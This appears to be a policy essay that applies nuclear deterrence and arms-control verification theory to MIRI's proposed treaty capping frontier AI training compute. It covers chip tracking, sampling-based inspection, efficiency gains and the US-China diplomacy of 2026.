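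Finally, deterrence requires leaders to control their forces, because a threat cannot stop an attack that nobody decided to make. But *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) argues that governments can also exploit the risk of mistakes caused by bad information, panic or mechanical failure. Nobody believes a man in a rowing boat who threatens to drown himself and his companion, but he can rock the boat and risk capsizing it. In the same way, a government that would never choose nuclear war over a distant city might still send troops there and accept a small risk of a war that neither side fully controls. Such a threat is believable because the risk is small, but a risk of 1 per cent a week adds up to about 41 per cent over a year.

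### When waiting looks worse than attacking

A simple calculation shows when the fear of surprise attack should lead even a peaceful government to strike first. Suppose that peace costs a state nothing, striking first costs it *a*, because some enemy weapons survive and hit back, and being struck first costs it *b*. If the state sees a chance *q* of an enemy attack, waiting costs it *qb* on average. Striking first is therefore the better choice when

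*q* > *a*/*b*.

If *a* is 80 and *b* is 100, the state should wait unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 80 per cent. If its first strike would destroy nearly all the enemy's weapons, so that *a* is only 10, it should strike once it thinks that chance is above 10 per cent. Its leaders may want peace just as much in both cases.

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". He found that a weapon can increase the danger to its owner by lowering the enemy's threshold. His example was unsheltered American missiles in Europe, which the Soviet Union could easily destroy in a surprise attack. They would add almost nothing to American retaliation, so *a* for the Soviet Union would stay at about 80. But they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union. If they raised *b* from 100 to 160, the Soviet threshold would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. Soviet leaders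 would also have more reason to expect an American attack, since the missiles were useful mainly for starting a war.

Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two states that both preferred peace could go to war because each one's fear of attack increased the other's. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking through madness or a mistake. If that chance is 20 per cent for both, each side still does better to wait, but if it is 80 per cent, both attack.

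Fear does not build up gradually in this model, because each side can see whether the chance of a mad or mistaken attack by the other is high enough to justify striking first. If neither side's chance is that high, neither has any further reason to fear an attack. If only one side's is, the other will strike first, and the side about to be attacked, knowing this, will strike as well. Fear can spiral when people react to each other's nervousness instead of calculating, because each sign of alarm then makes the other side more alarmed.

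A state can therefore benefit from making its enemy feel safer. Schelling gave the example of two business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they cannot do business. A government might similarly want its rival to have better warning systems.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

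On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alarm within minutes. Data from a training exercise had entered the live system.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, one after another. Relations between the two countries were very bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars showed no missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high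 clouds as rocket exhaust.

People who credit the safeguards point out that a second source contradicted the first on both occasions, and that Petrov could not have launched anything himself. They add that his superiors might have waited for the radars. People who credit luck note that the safeguards had not kept exercise data off the screens, and that another officer might have passed on the satellite warning as real. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied American nuclear accidents and near misses for a 1993 book and concluded that the safety system was less reliable than its good record suggested.

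The critical risk, the chance of an attack above which a state would strike, helps to show how much the safeguards helped. Suppose a warning system detects 95 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In calm times, when leaders put the chance of an attack on a given day at one in 100,000, an alarm raises it to only about 1 per cent. In a crisis, when they put it at one in 1,000, the same alarm raises it to 49 per cent. A state with a critical risk of 80 per cent would then wait, but one with a critical risk of 10 per cent would strike. If leaders first check an independent radar that would also detect 95 per cent of attacks, and it shows nothing, the chance falls below 5 per cent and both states would wait.

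Leaders have time to check a warning of attack only if their weapons could survive the attack. In *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) excerpts at length, Schelling describes the choice facing a government whose forces must launch within fifteen minutes or be lost. It can act on the warning and risk starting a war by mistake, or wait and risk losing its ability to retaliate. A government with missiles in submarines does not face this choice, and its enemy knows that it can take time to question an alarm.

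The absence of a nuclear war does not show how much was luck. If the risk had been 5 per cent every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of getting through 77 years without a war would be about 2 per cent, so a risk that high is unlikely. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would be 46 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with very good safeguards, but also with an annual risk of 1 per cent, which few people would knowingly accept.

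### Why the superpowers limited their defences

A missile defence can threaten a rival because it may work much better after its owner has struck first. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and one side also has 100 interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. Against a full attack, the interceptors stop 70 warheads and let 930 through, which saves very little. But if their owner strikes first and destroys 900 enemy missiles, only 100 can reply, and the interceptors stop 70 of those. If this cut the owner's losses from striking first from 80 to 40, its threshold for attacking would fall from 80 to 40 per cent. Its rival, knowing this, would have more reason to fear an attack.

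This was the main strategic argument for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin found it hard to accept that defending one's own country could be wrong. Five years later, in the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the two governments agreed that limits on defences would curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one to protect its capital and one to protect missile silos. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. Defending silos was consistent with the argument because it helped retaliatory weapons survive.

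The treaty also saved money. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, his memoir of Air Force planning, Kent describes a study he led for the Pentagon, which found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any system for limiting the damage of an attack by making the attack larger, and that this would cost less than the defence. That result shifted American policy towards forces that could survive and retaliate. A government gives up little by forgoing a defence that the enemy can cheaply defeat, so the treaty is weaker evidence that governments will accept vulnerability when defence would work.

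Limited missile defences may do less harm. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, found that nationwide defences built by either superpower against the other would generally make a first strike more tempting. But they thought a limited defence might be able to stop an accidental launch or a small country's missiles without having that effect. The United States gave a similar reason for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and then built a small system aimed mainly at North Korea. The nationwide shield that President Trump ordered in 2025, later named Golden Dome, is meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles too. If it worked, it would have the effect Kent and Thaler warned about.

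### Why limits above zero tolerate cheating

Deterrence also makes arms control easier to verify. If two states may each deploy 1,550 warheads and one hides another fifty, its arsenal grows by about 3 per cent and the other can still retaliate. If both have promised to have none, the fifty hidden warheads give their owner a monopoly. Inspectors therefore have to find nearly every hidden warhead under a total ban, but can miss a good many under the higher limit.

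Schelling showed how quickly the margin grows. He assumed that deterrence requires 100 missiles to survive an attack, and that each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one enemy missile. The table gives his results and the number of missiles a cheat would have to add.

| Missiles allowed to each side | Missiles needed to leave the victim with 100 | Missiles the cheat must add |
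|---|---|---|
| 200 | About 200 | Almost none |
| 400 | About 800 | 400 |
| 800 | About 2,400 | 1,600 |

A programme to build 1,600 missiles is very hard to hide, but under the lowest limit a state would hardly have to cheat at all. Schelling warned that this simplified calculation was not a strong argument for arms races, but he thought it showed that fewer weapons do not always make a balance more stable.

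The treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on this tolerance. *Deter and Downsize* (Anderson and McDonald, 2017) points out that none of them has required either country to count or reduce its whole warhead stockpile, so thousands of stored weapons stayed outside the limits. Neither government would have accepted this if a few uncounted warheads could have disarmed it.

Weapons that are hard to destroy can provide this margin without higher numbers. If each side kept 100 warheads on submarines that nobody could find, a state that secretly kept fifty more would be no better able to destroy the other side's. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) similarly found that the types of weapon in the superpowers' arsenals and how they were based mattered more than the total, and that cuts alone could make a first strike more likely.

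### Deterrence without weapons

In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell argued that deterrence could survive the abolition of nuclear weapons, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them and that knowledge could itself deter. Under his plan, states would destroy their weapons but keep an agreed level of readiness to rebuild them. If one country broke the ban, the countries it threatened would rearm too, and the violator would gain nothing. "Factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation," he wrote. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) traces the idea back to the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, which proposed spreading nuclear plants among several countries.

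Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argued that such a world would be much more dangerous in a crisis. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before World War II ended. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, so he expected any responsible government to keep some and assume that others had too. If a major war seemed likely, they would all race to rearm, so "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." The winner of that race might bomb its enemies' nuclear plants or demand their surrender before they could catch up.

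Schell's scheme depends on how long one side would have a monopoly. Suppose one country can rebuild its first weapons in 60 days and its rival in 90. If both start together, the faster country has a monopoly for 30 days. If the rival takes 20 days to notice, the monopoly lasts 50 days. The faster country can use that time to attack the factories that were supposed to deter it. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the same objection, saying that factories cannot deter other factories from producing their goods.

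In a "virtual" arsenal, a state keeps the ability to reassemble weapons but no assembled ones. Ford reports that Michael Mazarr, a supporter of the idea who edited a 1997 book on it, thought states very unlikely to adopt plans for firing weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford doubts that a country would hold back if it could prevent its rival from rearming, unless the rival's capacity to rebuild could survive an attack. A government could protect that capacity by hiding it, but hidden factories are hard to reconcile with a ban that relies on inspections. Schelling raised the same problem about stored warheads, since inspections would reveal their location.

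Bollfrass's *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009) argues that Schelling overrates what a handful of bombs could achieve. Destroying cities has not won wars, Bollfrass says, and small numbers of nuclear weapons are poor at defeating armies. He also thinks that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to matter, and that countries able to agree on abolition would already have settled their worst disputes and set up strong enforcement. He may be right about armies, but a government with even ten bombs aimed at its cities could hardly count on that. His point about settled disputes and enforcement assumes that relations stay good, whereas Schelling worried about what would happen if they broke down.

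### Pathogens, decisive leads and accidents

Mutual deterrence requires the victim to know who attacked, and an engineered pathogen can make that impossible. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist. In 2008 it blamed another, Bruce Ivins, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. That attack took place inside one country, and investigators had the envelopes. A contagious disease might spread for weeks before anybody suspected an attack.

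If an attacker sees only a 5 per cent chance that its victim will identify it, a threatened loss of 100 deters it only if it expects to gain less than 5. To deter the attack worth 20 in the earlier example, the victim would have to threaten a loss of more than 400. The victim would also risk punishing an innocent country. Most governments have another reason not to attack, because a contagious disease could spread to their own people, but that risk does not restrain a group that wants mass death or a government that believes it has a vaccine.

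A decisive lead removes a rival's ability to retaliate, though neither the first strike nor the defence has to be perfect. If the attack leaves the victim 20 warheads and the defences stop 90 per cent of them, only two land. If the victim has missile submarines, the attacker would first have to find them. Schelling thought that the US Navy had to look for ways of detecting submarines, but that Americans should hope none existed. In the speculative newsletter article *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that AI could make interceptors cheap enough to deploy by the thousand. The United States now has 44 interceptors. Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55 per cent, so together they could stop about 24 warheads. A state would therefore need enormously better defences, and its rivals would probably notice it building them.

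Rivals who notice may become dangerous before the lead is complete. The earlier formula assumed that peace costs nothing, but a state that expects its rival to dominate it will think differently. If peace now means a loss of *c*, the threshold for attacking becomes

*q* > (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*).

With *a* at 80 and *b* at 100, a state that expects no loss from peace should attack only if it sees more than an 80 per cent chance of being attacked. If it expects to lose 70, its threshold falls to 33 per cent. Once the expected loss exceeds 80, it should attack even if it is certain that its rival will not. Its ability to retaliate is still intact, but it may soon lose it. (Proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage start from this problem.)

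Threats deter by influencing a decision to attack, and an accident involves no such decision. In 1977 an influenza strain almost identical to ones from about 1950 reappeared and spread around the world. Many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and no government had anything to gain from its spread. Threats can still encourage governments to guard against accidents. Ellsberg expected Soviet leaders to work harder at preventing false alarms and unauthorised launches if a war looked worse to them.

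But this helps only if people recognise the danger. Suppose a laboratory expects to gain 50 from an experiment and would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000, it expects to lose 1 on average and goes ahead. Threatening it with a further loss of 1,000 after a catastrophe raises its expected loss only to 2. If the true chance is one in ten, the expected loss is 100 even without the punishment, but the laboratory still goes ahead because it relies on its own estimate. The same would hold for developers who wrongly believed they could control a superintelligence. A penalty of 60 for running the experiment at all would stop the laboratory, whatever it believed about the danger, provided others could detect the experiment before it went wrong.

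## Proposed limits on frontier AI training and how to check them

The most detailed plan for preventing dangerous AI experiments is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects a superintelligence built under present conditions to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop anyone from building one, possibly for decades, by limiting the size of training runs and tracking the chips used for them.

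### The MIRI draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the agreement, because most frontier AI development takes place there. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want nearly every state to join. The two countries would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and either could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body.

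The rules for a training run depend on its size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The state reports the code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that existed before the treaty, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

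The limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, about three times the limit. The run of 8.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the earlier example would be 860 times the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit training computation instead, with a safety margin. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

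The draft also treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended. American planners in 1946 wanted to treat any national enrichment plant as a breach for the same reason.

To make the limits verifiable, every state would register its large groups of AI chips within 120 days and keep them in declared sites open to inspection. A group would count as large if it had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which each perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in separate places that work together over fast connections would also count. States would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Tracking them is easier because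 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

### How quickly hidden chips reach the limits

If *n* chips each perform *v* operations a second and are busy a fraction *u* of the time, a run of *C* operations takes

*T* = *C* / (*n* × *v* × *u*)

seconds. The next table takes *v* as 10<sup>15</sup> and *u* as one half, and adds the assessment by Scher and colleagues of how hard each group of chips would be to find.

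| Chips | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Very difficult |

These times are for calculations with 16-bit numbers. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which the same chips process twice as fast. Scher and colleagues assume they will, so their times are half as long: 7.3 days and two years for 16 chips, and 11.7 days for 1,000 chips to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

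The hardest case is a hidden site with about 1,000 chips, which is small enough to escape notice but large enough to break the ban within weeks. If a government suspects such a site, the draft gives the accused state five days to explain itself, then 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Executive Council orders a visit. Following both steps takes six days. If the run uses 8-bit numbers, that leaves less than six days to detect it, get a Council decision, and stop the work. Satisfying *D* + *R* ≤ *B* would therefore require detecting the run almost at once.

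Crossing 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would not by itself produce a superintelligence, though, and the gap between the limit and the dangerous level gives inspectors more time. If the dangerous level were 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the 1,000 hidden chips would need more than six years to reach it, and 10,000 chips would need nearly eight months. Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, or therefore how much time the gap provides.

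A government could break out faster with its declared chips. With 100,000 of them, it could expel the inspectors and reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 23 days. The draft requires a state to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its chips before leaving, but a government could ignore this, as North Korea ignored the seals on its reactor. Scher and colleagues admit that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would be safer, since a violator might then need a decade to rebuild. They decided against it because it would prevent people from using existing AI systems. They mention other ways to slow a breakout, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, or keeping important data centres in third countries. Their draft relies instead on inspection and the threat of a response, which could extend to sabotage or, as a last resort,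 military attack.

### Finding the chips

Counting chips is the most mature check. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart notes that inspectors could start almost immediately with existing technology. They would visit data centres, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras, much as the IAEA does with nuclear material.

Satellites and electricity records help find sites that a state has not declared. Data centres with more than 10,000 chips are large, give off a lot of heat, and need substations and heavy power lines. Inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. These methods become much less effective as sites get smaller. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. A site with 1,000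 uses 0.7 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories.

For smaller groups of chips, investigators would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and the policing of smugglers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They stress that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If investigators traced 99 per cent of a million smuggled chips, the missing 10,000 could still reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in just over two days if gathered in one place. Small measurement errors cause the IAEA the same problem at big nuclear plants. The draft's 120-day deadline for registering every large group of chips also looks optimistic, since its own timetable allows two years to find groups of between 16 and 100.

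If other evidence pointed to a hidden site, a party could request a "challenge inspection", and each state would have to accept up to 20 a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, and because its initial members would be the United States and China, either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Without a similar rule, the draft would have the same veto problem as the Biological Weapons Convention. The two countries would then depend on their own intelligence agencies to monitor each other. The draft encourages this and forbids them to interfere with each other's satellites.

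### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one (inference), and the treaty bans only large-scale training. Even if inspectors know where the chips are, they would therefore need to distinguish training from inference, preferably without learning what the owner is working on.

Inspectors could restrict training by limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. In large training runs, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, while chips running a finished model need to communicate much less. With slower connections, the chips could still serve users but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic from outside and compare them with samples of known work. MIRI warns that it is hard to secure such indirect methods against a determined cheat, especially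 as developers find ways to train with less communication.

Inspectors could get stronger evidence by repeating some of the work. The operator would log each piece of computation and lodge a digital fingerprint of the result, which it could not change later. Devices on the network cables could record enough of the traffic to show that the log was complete. Inspectors would then pick pieces at random and run them again on computers that both sides trusted. If the results did not match, the log would be false. (Chips can round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors would have to allow for small discrepancies.)

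Sampling favours inspectors more here than it does with finished warheads, because a large training run consists of a vast number of small pieces. Suppose that a data centre with 100,000 chips claims to be doing only inference, but hides a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP over 30 days. The chips perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time, so the hidden run is 0.8 per cent of the total, and 300 random samples would have a 90 per cent chance of including some of it. If each sample were one minute of one chip's work, inspectors would have to repeat only five hours of one chip's work. To catch a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP with the same probability, they would need about 30,000 samples. Sampling would miss any work that never enters the log, so the checks on completeness matter as much as the sampling.

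Eventually the chips themselves could report their location or workload in signed messages that outsiders can check. Location would be easier to report than workload. A server would send the chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and MIRI points out that present chips could not stop a well-equipped state from extracting the key and using it to fake the chip's location. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips secure enough against a government trying to cheat undetected. Less secure versions could be ready within months.

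Researchers disagree about whether the whole system could work now. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss, and that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work. One scheme they describe needs simple verification hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that could run tests without revealing the secrets involved.

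Scher and colleagues, by contrast, believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. The two views are closer than they look, because the draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors can already confirm that a chip is off. Governments could therefore have a verifiable treaty now if they were willing to shut down a large part of the AI industry until the instruments were ready. The obstacle to starting early is more economic than technical, and few governments would accept the losses unless they were convinced that the danger was near.

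Even then, the most sensitive sites would remain a problem, because the draft treaty allows military and intelligence data centres to admit fewer foreign inspectors and use more automated checks. This makes the treaty easier to accept, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at those sites.

### Whistleblowers

A secret project needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, and any of them might report it. The draft would forbid retaliation against them, cancel secrecy contracts that stood in their way, and offer asylum to them and their families. (The nuclear safeguards system has no such protection.)

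Whistleblowing is more likely to expose large projects. If each participant has an independent 2 per cent chance of speaking out in a given year, a project with 50 people has a 64 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one with five people has a 10 per cent chance. The chances may be far lower in practice, since the Soviet Union hid the scale of Biopreparat, which had tens of thousands of employees, for some 16 years. Scher and colleagues expect more people to speak out about AI because those involved might fear for their own lives. That is plausible, but people who believed the project was dangerous would be the least likely to join it.

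### Why the limit weakens every year

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the amount needed falls threefold every year. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP three years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained today with 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much computation, or 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This result is very sensitive to the rate.

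| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is worth after three years | Time until it matches 10<sup>26</sup> today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.2 years |
| 5 times | 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2 years |

The threefold estimate is based on past progress, and the rate could be higher if AI systems take over much of the research. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

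Efficiency gains also shorten the warning time. In the earlier example, 1,000 hidden chips needed more than six years to reach a dangerous level of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. After three years of threefold annual gains, that level would fall to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the same chips would reach it in 86 days. To keep the original protection, the treaty would have to lower all its limits 27-fold, and the largest group of chips exempt from inspection would shrink from 16 to less than one. Inspectors would then have to monitor personal computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as both impractical and wrong.

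They therefore want to restrict research too. The draft covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods designed to avoid inspected sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this research and supervise the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. The United States has restricted ideas before, in its Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen.

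Verifying a ban on research would be much harder than counting chips. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations doing work close to the banned research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only about 5,000 people do technical work at the leading AI companies, and perhaps a few hundred are essential. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small team with ordinary computers could discover something important without a plant or unusual purchases that inspectors could detect. The ban would probably slow progress a great deal by ending publication, funding and open recruitment, but inspectors could not be confident that the banned research had stopped.

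The treaty would therefore have to adjust its limits as methods improved. Its technical body could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the Executive Council would have to agree to keep them lower after 30 days. So either great power could refuse to tighten a limit that suited it.

### Copied weights and the end of the treaty

A treaty cannot recall a model whose weights are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models and try only to prevent major improvements to them, so they set a lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training. The lower limit is easier to break, because a hidden group of 1,000 chips would exceed it in 2.3 days, and 16 chips that nobody has to declare would exceed it in less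 than five months.

Inspectors who find a secret store of plutonium can remove it, but a state that has finished training a forbidden model can keep copies of the weights in many places, and seizing its chips would not undo the training. The checks therefore have to work while training is under way.

Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the development of superintelligence much by themselves. If existing models could, they warned, governments would also have to monitor how people use AI, which would be more intrusive and might not be possible. Models may soon reach that point. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that their companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". A treaty that limits only training can therefore achieve less the longer governments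 wait.

The draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years solving problems in controlling AI, experts agreed on how to make a superintelligence safe, and states had strong safeguards against misuse and a jointly monitored project to build it. They leave the details open. These conditions are reasonable, but it would be hard to judge whether they had been met, since the people best able to assess them might also want to resume work, and either power could withhold its consent. Governments could instead agree on a fixed term and appoint a body at the start to set the conditions for lifting the restrictions. States might find that easier to sign than a ban with no clear end.

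The treaty would have serious drawbacks even if it worked. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information, and handing governments powers they could abuse. They consider this better than a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower, or who expects advanced AI to save many lives soon, could reasonably disagree.

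### What nuclear safeguards can and cannot teach

Inspectors can count both uranium and AI chips, but they differ in ways that affect how far the nuclear methods carry over.

| | Nuclear material | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| **What inspectors count** | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips and the operations they perform |
| **The dangerous amount** | Fixed by physics | Unknown, and falling as methods improve |
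| **After production** | Each bomb uses up its material | Anyone with the weights can copy them |
| **Traces left behind** | Particles that inspectors can find years later | Heat and power use during the run, and afterwards only records |
| **Other secrets nearby** | Few at a civilian enrichment plant | Many, because one data centre may serve companies, armies and spies |

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, addresses the last difference and argues that monitoring and secrecy can make each other worse. In his account, the transparency-security trade-off leads an inspected state to restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use those doubts to demand more access, which increases the inspected state's fear of espionage.

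AI could speed up this cycle. Even a record of when chips are busy could reveal when a laboratory trains its models, or how fast a state could mobilise its computing power, if software combined it with satellite images, hiring data and publications. The inspected state also has to consider what future systems might find in data inspectors have already stored. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal fails once inspections improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict too much. By Daley's argument, better analysis of old data could push a deal past that point without any new inspections.

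History supports the individual claims in this argument better than the argument as a whole. Governments have refused inspections for fear of spying, and opponents of a test ban exploited technical doubts. But better instruments have usually made agreement easier, as they did for SALT I and in the test-ban talks. AI training may be different because a data centre's logs reveal a great deal about its owner, whereas a photograph of a silo reveals little besides the silo.

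Daley proposes that inspected states should be able to check exactly what the instruments collect, keep and disclose, so that nobody has to trust the inspectors' discretion. Researchers have shown on six limited verification tasks that they can measure and reduce information leaks, but Daley notes that these results do not show a whole system would withstand a hostile government. He also wants the two sides to test candidate methods together before they settle their negotiating positions. Scientists did this for nuclear test verification, but their work took two decades, and AI verification would need results much sooner.

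He has in mind a more modest agreement than MIRI's, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping their size. He thinks it could suit both sides if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If the leading country expects its lead to become permanent, it has little reason to give its rival advance notice of its training runs. The argument that a race to superintelligence would ruin the winner gives even the leading country a reason to accept limits, but only if its government believes the argument.

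### Diplomacy in 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories include Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They disagree with one another. One Google employee thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach would still be better than panic in a crisis.

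Some analysts responded by looking for steps worth taking whether or not a slowdown proves necessary. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm, and warn that governments could regulate badly. But they recommend developing verification technology now, because distrustful states will not be able to reach an agreement without it. Such research would cost little compared with a treaty and would help under almost any policy.

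Whether the United States could slow down without China is disputed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the United States could probably keep much of its lead. This weakens the usual objection to American restraint, but a treaty would still be needed to stop superintelligence altogether, because Chinese companies would keep advancing, though more slowly.

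The argument has not persuaded the American government. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who see American calls for a slowdown as a way to hold China back. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the article relays comments from China's *Global Times*. One of the experts, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wants the others to do so. These experts are commentators and not the Chinese government, but their suspicion shows why neither government would put much trust in an unverified promise.

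At a summit in Washington in late September, President Trump and President Xi set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House now calls all AI "super intelligence", so the dialogue's name does not mean it covers only systems beyond human ability. Neither side said what would count as an incident. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined plans to exchange information on testing advanced models before release and on preserving human control. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

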